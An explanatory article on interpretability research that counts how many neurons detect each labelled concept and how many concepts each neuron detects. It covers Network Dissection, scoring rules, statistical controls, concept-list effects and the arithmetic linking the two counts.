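# Counting neurons per concept and concepts per neuron: what the counts reveal about a neural network's representations

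## Neurons, concepts and the two counts

Neuron coverage and concept coverage are two counts that describe how a neural network represents the properties of its inputs. A network that sorts photographs or continues a text contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers can test every neuron in one part of the network against a list of named concepts, such as "dog" or "past tense", and record which neurons respond to which concepts. Neuron coverage is the number of neurons that detect a given concept, and concept coverage is the number of concepts that a given neuron detects. The two counts give a rough first idea of how a network divides what it has learned among its neurons, and so of whether people can understand or change the network one neuron at a time.

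### Neurons, activations and labelled concepts

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs fit the training data, without anyone assigning a role to any particular neuron.

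*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Its first layers turn pixels into edges and colours, and its last layers assemble these into noses, eyes, wheels and headlights. A photograph of a red car should activate the "red" neuron strongly and the "nose" neuron weakly. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. Each filter channel then counts as one neuron, and researchers reduce its grid of values to a single number, such as the largest value.

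Real neurons are less tidy, as Pei and colleagues themselves point out. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tested labels for 64 neurons of a scene-recognition network, using pictures from Google Images. One neuron, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of the snowy-mountain pictures but also on 53% of the others, so whether it detects snowy mountains depends on how strict the test is.

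A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested neurons in seven language models against more than 100 properties of text, including verb tense and the programming language of a file. For a property of a whole passage, such as being in French, researchers can average a neuron's activation over the passage. A neuron with a high average on French passages and a low one on English and German passages is a candidate French detector.

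In these counts, a concept is anything that a labelled dataset marks as present or absent in each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a concept more broadly, as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A separate word, "feature", is useful for a property that the network itself represents, named or unnamed.

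In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept in the most literal way, as the set of examples to which it applies. A neuron also defines a set, the inputs that activate it, so testing the neuron against the concept means comparing the two sets. A neuron may therefore look muddled only because people have no name for the set of inputs that activate it. Both counts are limited in the same way, because they include only the concepts that somebody thought to label.

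### The detection table

The counts start from two grids of numbers, which Knauer and Rodner (2026) describe in a general form in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. One grid holds the activation of each neuron on each sample, and the other labels each concept 1 or 0 on each sample. A measure of agreement between one neuron's activations and one concept's labels gives a score for that pair. If the score exceeds a stated threshold, the neuron is a detector of the concept. Repeating this for every pair fills in a detection table, with neurons as rows and concepts as columns. Here is an invented example for a layer of three neurons.

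| | dog | wheel | snow | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Neuron B | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Neuron C | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

Counting down a column gives a concept's neuron coverage, which is two for "dog" and one each for "wheel" and "snow". Counting along a row gives a neuron's concept coverage, which is one each for A and B and two for C. Let D(i, j) be 1 if neuron i detects concept j and 0 otherwise. The neuron coverage of concept j is the sum of D(i, j) over all neurons i, and the concept coverage of neuron i is the sum over all concepts j. Dividing neuron coverage by the number of neurons, and concept coverage by the number of concepts, gives shares, which are easier to compare across layers of different sizes.

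The row totals and the column totals both add up to the number of "yes" cells, here four. So the average neuron coverage times the number of concepts always equals the average concept coverage times the number of neurons. In a layer of 500 neurons tested on 100 concepts, an average concept coverage of 1 means an average neuron coverage of 5. Knowing both averages therefore adds little to knowing one, and it is more informative to look at which cells contain a "yes".

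Reading such a grid in both directions is an established practice. *HINT* (2022) arranges its scores in the same way. Sorting a column finds the neurons that contribute most to a concept, and sorting a row shows whether a neuron scores highly on several concepts. *HINT* notes that the scores alone do not determine exactly how many neurons are responsible for a concept. Any count therefore requires choosing a cutoff, and the paper's experiments take the top few neurons.

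The two directions can also give different answers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three neurons cover the concept "tiger", but one of them is also active on cars. A search that starts from the concept will find that neuron, even though "tiger" does not fully describe what it stands for.

### Other meanings of "coverage"

Both terms have competing uses, the oldest of which comes from software testing, where programmers measure how much of a program's code a set of tests runs. Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks and defined "neuron coverage" as the share of neurons that a set of test inputs activates. *RobOT* (2021) describes a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold. In the cars-and-faces network, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, which gives a coverage of 0.625. Neuron coverage uses no concepts or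 labels, and it gives one number per test set, whereas the count in the detection table gives one number per concept.

The testing measure, neuron coverage, was meant to expose untested behaviour. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input could run 100% of a system's code while activating fewer than 10% of its neurons. Testers later developed many variants of the measure, but doubts also emerged. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites work in which aiming for higher neuron coverage led to fewer useful test inputs. That dispute has no bearing on how networks represent concepts.

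The meaning of "concept coverage" is less settled. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise satellite images. Their coverage count is the number of land-cover classes matched by at least one unit in the whole set. They also count concepts per unit, which is what "concept coverage" means in the detection table, but they call it something else. Of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland, a typical number in one of the model's summaries matched 12.

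Two other uses of "coverage" are less closely related to these counts. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), coverage is a geometric score that depends on how widely a set of concept vectors spreads out, and random vectors scored higher on it than trained ones. The "coverage score" in the snowy-mountain study measures how well one label fits one neuron (0.986 in that case). From here on, a concept's neuron coverage is the number of neurons that detect it, and a neuron's concept coverage is the number of listed concepts that it detects.

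### Four patterns, and why they matter

Four arrangements are common. In a one-to-one code, only one neuron detects a given concept, and it detects nothing else on the list. In a redundant code, several neurons carry the same information about a concept, so the network can lose some of them and still represent the concept. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, as neuron C does to wheels and snow. In an entangled layer, most concepts are spread across many neurons, and most neurons respond to many concepts.

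A table can suggest one of these patterns without establishing it. The "dog" column would look the same whether neurons A and B are redundant or A responds to poodles and B to huskies.

These differences matter when editing or monitoring individual neurons. Suppose an engineer tries to stop a language model from writing French by holding one French-detecting neuron at zero. If the code is one-to-one and the model relies on that neuron, the model stops writing French and keeps its other abilities. If the code is redundant, the model keeps writing French because other neurons supply the same information. If the neuron is polysemantic, silencing it also damages some unrelated ability. In an entangled layer, there may be no neuron worth removing, and the engineer needs to work on some other unit. A monitor that uses one neuron to detect a concept will raise false alarms if the neuron is polysemantic,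 and it can miss cases if the concept depends on several neurons.

A detection table records only that activations and labels go together, which is not enough for editing. In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that a neuron for "blue" would have to activate strongly at the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue things when somebody changes its value. The first two conditions concern detection, but testing the third requires an experiment on the running model. They add that even a successful experiment does not guarantee control, since an intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another.

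### From grandmother cells to labelled units

Neuroscientists argued about how single cells relate to concepts long before anyone could count units in an artificial network. In 1953 Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina as "bug detectors", and in the 1960s Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" neurons that each stand for one familiar thing. The term that stuck, "grandmother cell", comes from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin made up for MIT students around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds several thousand cells that respond only to a mother, removes them from a patient obsessed with his own mother, and moves on to grandmother cells. The mother cells have a concept coverage of one and a neuron coverage in the thousands, so the surgeon has to remove all of them.

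The opposing view holds that the brain uses distributed codes. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* defines a distributed representation as one in which the category can be identified only from the activity of several cells together, and the patterns for different things overlap. The main argument for such codes is that they can represent more things with the same number of cells. Ten cells can represent ten objects if each cell stands for one object, but they can form 1,024 patterns if each can be on or off. *A specialized face-processing network consistent with the representational geometry* (2015) applies this reasoning to the face-processing areas of the monkey brain and concludes that they have too few neurons to give every individual a separate cell.

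In 2005, recordings from the brains of epilepsy patients revived the other side. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly anything else the researchers showed. It is often cited as a grandmother cell, but it fits that description badly on both counts. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) argues that there must be many such cells, because an electrode would never have hit the only one. The cell also responded to more than one concept. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) reports that it later responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. Screening sessions in this line of work used about 97 people and objects on average, so researchers can't know what else a cell would have responded to. A short list of concepts limits what they can learn about an artificial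 neuron in the same way.

In artificial networks, the distributed view came first. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over several units. When deep networks began to succeed in the 2010s, researchers inspected them by hand and reported single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. These reports showed that such neurons exist, but not how common they are. Network Dissection, a method introduced in 2017, addressed that question for vision networks by scoring every unit against a large set of labelled images.

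Once every unit had a label, researchers could count how many units shared each concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas labelled each of 512 units in an image network with its best-fitting concept. Each concept they used was the best fit for 2.61 units on average, and 42% of the concepts were used for only one unit. Allowing labels to combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "not" lowered the average for the same units to 1.03 units per label, and 97% of the labels were unique.

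Knauer and Rodner searched for a grandmother cell among 2,304 neurons of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They used hospital patients' diagnosis codes as concepts. Their measure of selectivity divides a neuron's association with one code by the sum of its associations with all codes, so a neuron associated with only one code would score 1. The highest score was 0.73, which they judged too low for a grandmother cell. A shorter list of codes tends to raise the score, so it depends on the list as well as the neuron.

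## Deciding that a neuron detects a concept

To turn a neuron's numerical activations into a yes or no in each cell of the detection table, researchers choose which inputs to use, how strong an activation counts as firing, how to score the match between firing and labels, and how high the score must be for a yes. Both counts are totals of these yeses, so a different choice can change them even when the network stays the same.

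### Network Dissection step by step

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out a procedure for deciding whether a neuron in a convolutional image network detects a concept. They assembled Broden, a collection of labelled pictures covering 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The procedure for a neuron k and a concept c has six steps.

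1. Run every picture x through the network and keep the neuron's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each position in the picture.
2. Choose a firing threshold for this neuron, such that its activation exceeds the threshold at 0.5% of all positions in the whole collection.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. Call this region M(x).
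4. Compare M(x) with L(x), the region labelled as the concept, and compute the score below.
5. Call the neuron a detector of the concept if the score exceeds 0.04.
6. If a neuron passes for several concepts, keep only the one with the highest score. Then count the distinct concepts that remain, which gives the layer's number of "unique detectors".

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

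IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels that lie in at least one. A perfect match scores 1, and two regions with no shared pixels score 0. The sums include only pictures that have labels of the concept's type, so pictures where nobody labelled textures don't lower a texture detector's score.

The sixth step limits every neuron's concept coverage to one, so the number of unique detectors cannot show whether a neuron is polysemantic. That number also does not show redundancy, because a concept with one detector and a concept with thirty each add one to it.

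### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. At a score of 0.04, only 4% of the pixels in the combined region belong to both the neuron and the concept. Even the best examples in the paper score about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, few neurons pass the cut-off for any concept. About a quarter of the concepts match at least one neuron, and as many as 37 neurons match "airplane".

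The firing threshold partly explains these low scores. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a neuron that fires on 0.5% of pixels can score at most 0.005/0.10, or 0.05, even if it never fires outside the concept. Concepts that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of pixels cannot reach 0.04. A neuron that fires at random positions scores 0.005 or less on average, so the cut-off is at least eight times the chance level. These figures ignore the restriction to pictures with labels of the right type. A score of 0.04 is therefore evidence of a real association, but it does not show that the neuron follows the concept closely.

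Years before this criticism, Bau and colleagues had written that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. They give no counts at other cut-offs to support this. If they are right, their finding that ResNet has more unique detectors than three other image networks, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, does not depend on the cut-off, but an absolute count such as 37 airplane neurons still does. The order does change if the number of unique detectors is divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also reported this measure in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the same work, and VGG came first.

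Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. They showed people 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable.

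A few strong examples can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of neurons whose top pictures consistently showed heads, but the mixture's IoU over the whole collection was lower than the best single neuron's.

### Scoring rules compared on one neuron

Many datasets label whole pictures or tokens, not pixels, and researchers can then score a neuron in several ways. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a dog, and a neuron fires on 270 pictures, 90 of which show a dog. The table gives six scores for this neuron, first with correct labels and then with two kinds of damaged labels.

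| Score | What it measures | Correct labels | Half the dog labels missing | Dog labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of dog pictures that make the neuron fire | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Precision | Share of firings that occur on dog pictures | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| F1 | A combined average of precision and recall | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| IoU | Dog pictures with firing, divided by pictures with a dog, firing or both | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
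| Accuracy | Share of all pictures on which firing and label agree | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random dog picture activates the neuron more than a random other picture | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It uses the full range of activations, so it needs no firing threshold. For simplicity, the neuron in the table is assumed to have only two activation levels, and ties count as half.

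With correct labels and a cut-off of 0.5, the neuron is a dog detector according to recall, accuracy and AUROC, but not according to precision, F1 or IoU. Accuracy is especially uninformative for a rare concept, since a neuron that never fired would score 0.99. F1 and IoU always rank neurons in the same order, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but a cut-off of 0.5 is stricter for IoU than for F1.

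The last two columns follow two sanity checks that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied to 18 scoring rules. The missing-labels test deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random. The extra-labels test adds random labels until the concept has twice as many. The score should fall in both tests, because the damaged labels describe the neuron less well. The paper ran the tests on neurons and classifiers from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

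Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed, meaning that their scores fell in more than 90% of cases in every test. As the table defines them, recall failed the missing-labels test and precision failed the extra-labels test. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap these two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the neuron's firing.) AUROC, computed as in the table, fell in only 53% of the real missing-labels cases.

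The rules fail mainly because of rarity. Removing half the dog labels adds 50 dog pictures to the 9,900 without dogs, which hardly changes that group's average. Nearly all the rules passed the extra-labels test for neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, but many real neurons fire less often.

Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. They also compared the rules on neurons whose correct label they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how consistently each rule scored correct labels above incorrect ones (1 is perfect). Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 and IoU reached 0.81. One likely reason is that F1 and IoU convert activations to yes or no before scoring, which discards information.

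### Sensitivity without selectivity

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* shows how much a scoring rule can affect real counts. It confirmed a neuron's label if at least 80% of the pictures retrieved for that label activated the neuron, which is a cut-off on recall alone. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed. The snowy-mountain neuron described earlier is one of six with that label, and it was also active on 53% of the other pictures. A "fence" neuron was active on 99% of fence pictures and 78% of the others.

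Such a neuron is sensitive, because it rarely misses its concept, but not selective. If one picture in a hundred showed a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the neuron's firings would be on snowy mountains. If the study had also required a neuron to be active on fewer than half of the other pictures, only 14 of the 32 neurons would have passed, and the neuron coverage of "snowy mountain" would have fallen from six to two.

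The study also tested whether activations were stronger on target pictures than on others, and 29 of the 32 neurons passed at the usual 5% significance level. A significant difference can still be small. For example, one neuron labelled "field" passed even though it was active on 75% of the non-target pictures in that test.

The strength of the snowy-mountain neuron's activations shows its selectivity more clearly. Its median activation was 5.99 on target pictures and 0.23 on the others. The study's figures suggest that almost any activation above zero counted as firing, so a higher threshold would probably have made this neuron look much more selective.

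Average activation has the same weakness as recall. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) notes that a neuron with a high average on pictures of its concept may fire just as strongly on many other pictures, so it adds a comparison with random pictures. *ConceptTracer* (2026) likewise measures how strongly a neuron is associated with a concept separately from how specialised the neuron is.

### Detections by chance

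Even a good test produces false detections if researchers apply it often enough. Suppose they test every pairing of 10,000 neurons with 500 concepts, and the test wrongly gives a "yes" for one unrelated pair in a thousand. With 5 million pairs, they will get about 5,000 false detections even if no neuron is related to any concept. That is an average of ten "detectors" per concept, which looks like redundancy.

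The same errors distort the count of concepts per neuron. Each neuron has an average of 0.5 false detections. If the errors are independent, about 3,000 neurons will appear to detect exactly one concept and look specialised, and about 900 will appear to detect two or more and look polysemantic.

Researchers can reduce false detections by using a stricter test. To expect only 0.05 false detections in the whole table, they would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, which would also exclude many weak but real detectors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those that researchers accept. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it for 72 tests of whether chosen neurons influence a model's output more than random neurons do. Of 43 significant results,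 42 remained significant after the correction. With millions of tests and weaker effects, the correction can remove far more.

Researchers can also estimate the number of false positives directly, by shuffling each concept's labels among the inputs and repeating the count. Shuffling keeps the number of labels and the neuron's activations the same but breaks any connection between the labels and the activations. The number of detectors found after shuffling is therefore an estimate of how many of the original ones are false.

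Testing each cell separately this way takes many shuffles. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. Comparing the total number of detections in the real and shuffled tables is more practical.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, used a similar control for protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. In one such model, ESM-3, they selected 3,394 neurons that were important for recognising repeated segments. They scored each neuron by AUROC against more than a hundred concepts, such as single amino acids and groups of similar ones, and labelled it with the highest-scoring concept.

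Choosing the highest of so many scores makes even a meaningless neuron look better than chance. To account for this, Pomerants and colleagues built a baseline by replacing each concept's tokens with a random set of equal size and again keeping each neuron's highest AUROC. Almost all the neurons' real scores were far above this baseline, so luck and the choice of the best match cannot explain them. The chosen label may still be wrong, because a neuron that responds to one amino acid would also score above the baseline on many groups that contain it.

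Two details of the method affect the counts. For a few concepts, such as the token that marks the start of a sequence, Pomerants and colleagues required an AUROC of at least 0.99, because lower scores did not reliably identify specific neurons. Such tokens are rare, and AUROC is most lenient for rare concepts. The neurons can have negative activations, and the researchers counted a consistently negative response as a match. One ESM-3 neuron's activation rises for the amino acid phenylalanine and falls for tyrosine, so a single label leaves out one of these responses.

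Controls with shuffled labels or random tokens do not show whether a detection depends on training, because a network with random weights still passes on information about its inputs, and some of its neurons will follow a concept by chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports an example from a model that writes computer code. Simple classifiers used all the neurons in a layer to predict whether a word such as "for" was working as Python code or had some other role, such as part of a comment. With shuffled labels, they were right 50% of the time. With true labels, their median accuracy on the layer's neurons was 80% when the network was untrained, and they were almost always right when it was trained. The gap between 50% and 80% comes from the inputs and the network's design, but a researcher using only a shuffled-label control would have attributed it to learning.

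As another control, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation, which loses no information. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. It would have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every mixture. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above a rotated layer, and the network classified scenes with 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without rotation. The detectors therefore depend on how the network arranges information among its neurons, even though its accuracy hardly does. The drop in detectors also addresses part of the criticism of the 0.04 cut-off, since a cut-off that let almost anything through would have produced similar counts before and after the rotation.

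Small samples add uncertainty of their own. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the sampling error of several scores. For AUROC, the error exceeds the following margin with probability at most δ:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of inputs and ρ is the share that show the concept. For the dog example, n is 10,000 and ρ is 0.01, which gives a margin of 0.14 at δ = 0.05. A guarantee for 500 equally common concepts at once requires dividing δ by 500, which raises the margin to 0.22. For a single concept that appears in one picture in a thousand, the margin is 0.43. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but an AUROC of 0.9 based on ten positive examples is weak evidence. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy needed the fewest samples to become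 stable, but it is also one of the rules that failed both sanity checks.

### How the concept list shapes the counts

Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron may score poorly if its concept is missing from the list. It may also receive the label of a similar concept. People described one AlexNet neuron as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another neuron as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered". Researchers disagree about how to treat neurons with no matching name.

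Labels can also be missing from individual inputs. If a dataset labels only the main object in each picture, a street scene with a dog in the background counts as a picture without a dog, and a perfect dog detector will appear to make false alarms. Generated pictures have the same problem when researchers use the prompts as labels, because a prompt does not list everything in the picture.

Nested labels cause double counting. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Its IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". The neuron's concept coverage is four with a cut-off of 0.3, two with 0.6 and one with 0.9, even though "pet" alone describes it perfectly. If "pet" were not on the list of concepts, the best label would be "dog".

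Neuron coverage has the same problem. Ten dog neurons and ten cat neurons can give "animal" a neuron coverage of 20, even if no neuron responds to animals in general. Using precision to decide what a neuron detects makes this worse, because a neuron that fires only on dogs also has perfect precision for "animal".

Keeping only the best label for each neuron avoids the double counting but makes each count depend on which other labels are on the list. If someone adds "poodle", some neurons labeled "dog" may be relabeled "poodle", which lowers the neuron coverage of "dog". The protein study included 110 overlapping groups of amino acids that can replace one another in evolution. Pomerants and colleagues argue that the overlap does no harm because each neuron receives only its best match. That argument is reasonable for naming neurons but is not enough for counting the detectors of each group,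 because adding a group can lower the counts of similar ones.

Correlated labels are harder to correct, because two different concepts can occur on the same inputs. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, so no score computed from those pictures can distinguish a neuron that detects basketballs from one that detects the color orange. Yan and colleagues describe a medical example in which a neuron in a chest X-ray model seems to detect cloudy areas of the lung but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

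Choosing negative examples that resemble the positive ones partly solves this problem. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) takes both from the same proteins, so a neuron cannot score well merely by recognising the protein. It also selects neurons on one half of the proteins and scores them on the other half, so a lucky choice doesn't inflate the score. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles labels only among words with similar frequency, length and type, so a concept beats the shuffled version only if it predicts more than these surface properties. Matching examples in these ways does not remove correlations that researchers didn't think to look for.

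### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam tries to control for correlated labels by generating the inputs with a program, which writes three sets of prompts. The study covers 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and the concepts are elements of Python, such as the "for" loop.

- Set A contains the element in its normal role. The names, nesting and nearby code vary at the rates found in real Python files.
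- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment or as part of a longer name. The program tries to give it the same kinds of nearby code as set A.
- Set C contains ordinary code, written without any particular element in mind.

For each neuron, Wilam takes the average activation at the word in set A and subtracts the average in set B. This removes the response to the word itself and leaves the response to its role. Wilam then divides the difference by the neuron's normal spread, measured on set C. A value of 2 means that the role raises the activation two normal spreads above its level for the word alone. The calibrated concept profile is the list of these values, one per neuron.

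A neuron's normal spread depends on where in the code it is measured, so Wilam measures it separately for 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token types and five parts of the prompt. These measurements are the "yardstick" for the profile.

As one of nine checks, the program also draws sets A and B a second time, with the same eight basic code shapes but new names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the unit of noise for comparing profiles. This distance understates the full uncertainty because both draws share the same shapes.

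| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draw | Whether new surroundings change the profile | Median similarity of 0.986, where 1 is identical |
| Convergence | How many prompts the profile needs | 56 of 720 in the median case |
| Length | Whether longer prompts change the profile | More than 5% of neurons affected for eight elements |
| Re-weighting | Whether a different mix of surrounding code changes the profile | Median change of 2.34 noise units |
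| Calibration | Whether the error ranges are wide enough | Too narrow for 33 of 188 elements |
| Companions | Whether sets A and B have similar nearby code | Mismatch in all eight elements tested |
| Shuffled labels | Whether a profile remains after mixing sets A and B | Real profile 10.7 times the chance threshold (median) |
| Split halves | Whether two halves of one set produce a profile | Real profile 12.8 times the chance threshold (median) |
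| Yardstick floor | Whether the minimum allowed spread affects the profile | Almost no effect |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks can rule out using the method, and all 31 elements tested passed both. The other seven checks show the limits of what we can conclude from a profile. For example, the re-weighting result means that a profile describes an element within a particular mix of code, so profiles from different mixes are not directly comparable.

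For each element, Wilam selects the 5% of neurons with the largest values, or 7,373 neurons, as the ones that carry it. This rule fixes the neuron coverage of every element in advance, so the number is not a finding about the model. It also fixes the average concept coverage at about 8.5 across the 169 elements in the main analysis. The method can show which neurons belong to each set and how unevenly the sets share them. The selected neurons affect the model's predictions. For 14 of 16 elements tested at the end of the main training run, setting these neurons to zero increased the model's error more than zeroing random sets of the same size did on average.

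The sets of neurons for "for" in an ordinary loop and "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list, overlapped by about 26%. Two random sets would overlap by 5%, and two draws for the ordinary loop overlapped by 87%. A concept list that treated both uses as one concept would therefore merge two largely different groups of neurons.

Wilam then repeated the selection with coarser yardsticks, which combined some of the 20 kinds of position. Depending on the yardstick, the new sets shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones. Changing the yardstick replaced more neurons than redrawing the prompts did for between 78 and 167 of the 169 elements. Two researchers who used the same model, prompts and 5% rule but different yardsticks could therefore report identical neuron coverage and still disagree about a quarter of the neurons.

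## What the two counts can tell apart

Once researchers choose the inputs, thresholds and concept list, the detection table is a grid of ones and zeros. Simple arithmetic limits what they can learn about the network from the table's totals.

### One sum, counted twice

Suppose the table has N neurons and M concepts. Let r(i) be the concept coverage of neuron i, and let c(j) be the neuron coverage of concept j. Every detection lies in exactly one row and exactly one column, so the row totals and the column totals have the same sum, as they did in the first example table:

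Σ r(i) = Σ c(j) = T, the number of detections

Mathematicians call this argument double counting. Since the average neuron coverage is T/M and the average concept coverage is T/N, it follows that

M × average neuron coverage = T = N × average concept coverage

Take a layer with 512 neurons, 64 concepts and 1,024 detections. The averages are 1,024/64 = 16 neurons per concept and 1,024/512 = 2 concepts per neuron. All of these layers have those averages:

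- The neurons form 32 groups of 16, and each group detects its own pair of concepts.
- Sixteen neurons detect all 64 concepts, and the other 496 detect nothing on the list.
- All 512 neurons detect the same two concepts, and the other 62 concepts have no detector.

Silencing the 16 neurons in the layer with 16 busy neurons would remove all of that layer's detections. In the layer with 32 groups, silencing 16 neurons would remove at most 32 of the 1,024 detections. The averages are the same for both layers, so they cannot show which kind of code a layer uses.

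The ratio of the two averages is even less informative because it always equals N/M, here 8, and the researcher chooses M by writing the concept list. The two averages are identical when expressed as shares, since 16 of 512 neurons and 2 of 64 concepts are both 3.1%, the share of cells that contain a "yes".

The distributions are more useful. A histogram of concept coverage would show 512 neurons with 2 concepts each in the grouped layer, but 16 neurons with 64 concepts each and 496 with none in the layer where a few neurons cover many concepts.

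### The four patterns in miniature

The tables below show each pattern in its purest form. A dash means no detection.

One-to-one code:

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | – | – | – | 1 |
| Neuron B | – | yes | – | – | 1 |
| Neuron C | – | – | yes | – | 1 |
| Neuron D | – | – | – | yes | 1 |
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | T = 4 |

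Redundant code:

| | dog | wheel | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | – | 1 |
| Neuron B | yes | – | 1 |
| Neuron C | – | yes | 1 |
| Neuron D | – | yes | 1 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 2 | T = 4 |

Polysemantic neurons:

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Neuron B | – | – | yes | yes | 2 |
| Neuron coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | T = 4 |

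Entangled layer:

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | yes | yes | – | 3 |
| Neuron B | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Neuron C | yes | – | yes | yes | 3 |
| Neuron D | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | T = 12 |

If no neuron detects more than one concept, the totals determine the whole table except for which neuron is which. The neurons fall into separate groups, one per concept, and each concept's neuron coverage is the size of its group. Likewise, if no concept has more than one detector, the totals determine the table except for which concept is which. The totals can be ambiguous only when some neurons detect several concepts and some concepts have several detectors.

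A real layer can contain several patterns at once, as in this example:

| | dog | wheel | snow | grass | water | Concept coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Neuron B | yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Neuron C | – | yes | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Neuron D | – | – | – | yes | – | 1 |
| Neuron E | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | T = 5 |

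Both averages are 1, as in the one-to-one code, but here only "grass" is matched one-to-one with a neuron. "Dog" may be redundant, neuron C looks polysemantic, neuron E matches nothing on the list, and "water" has no detector.

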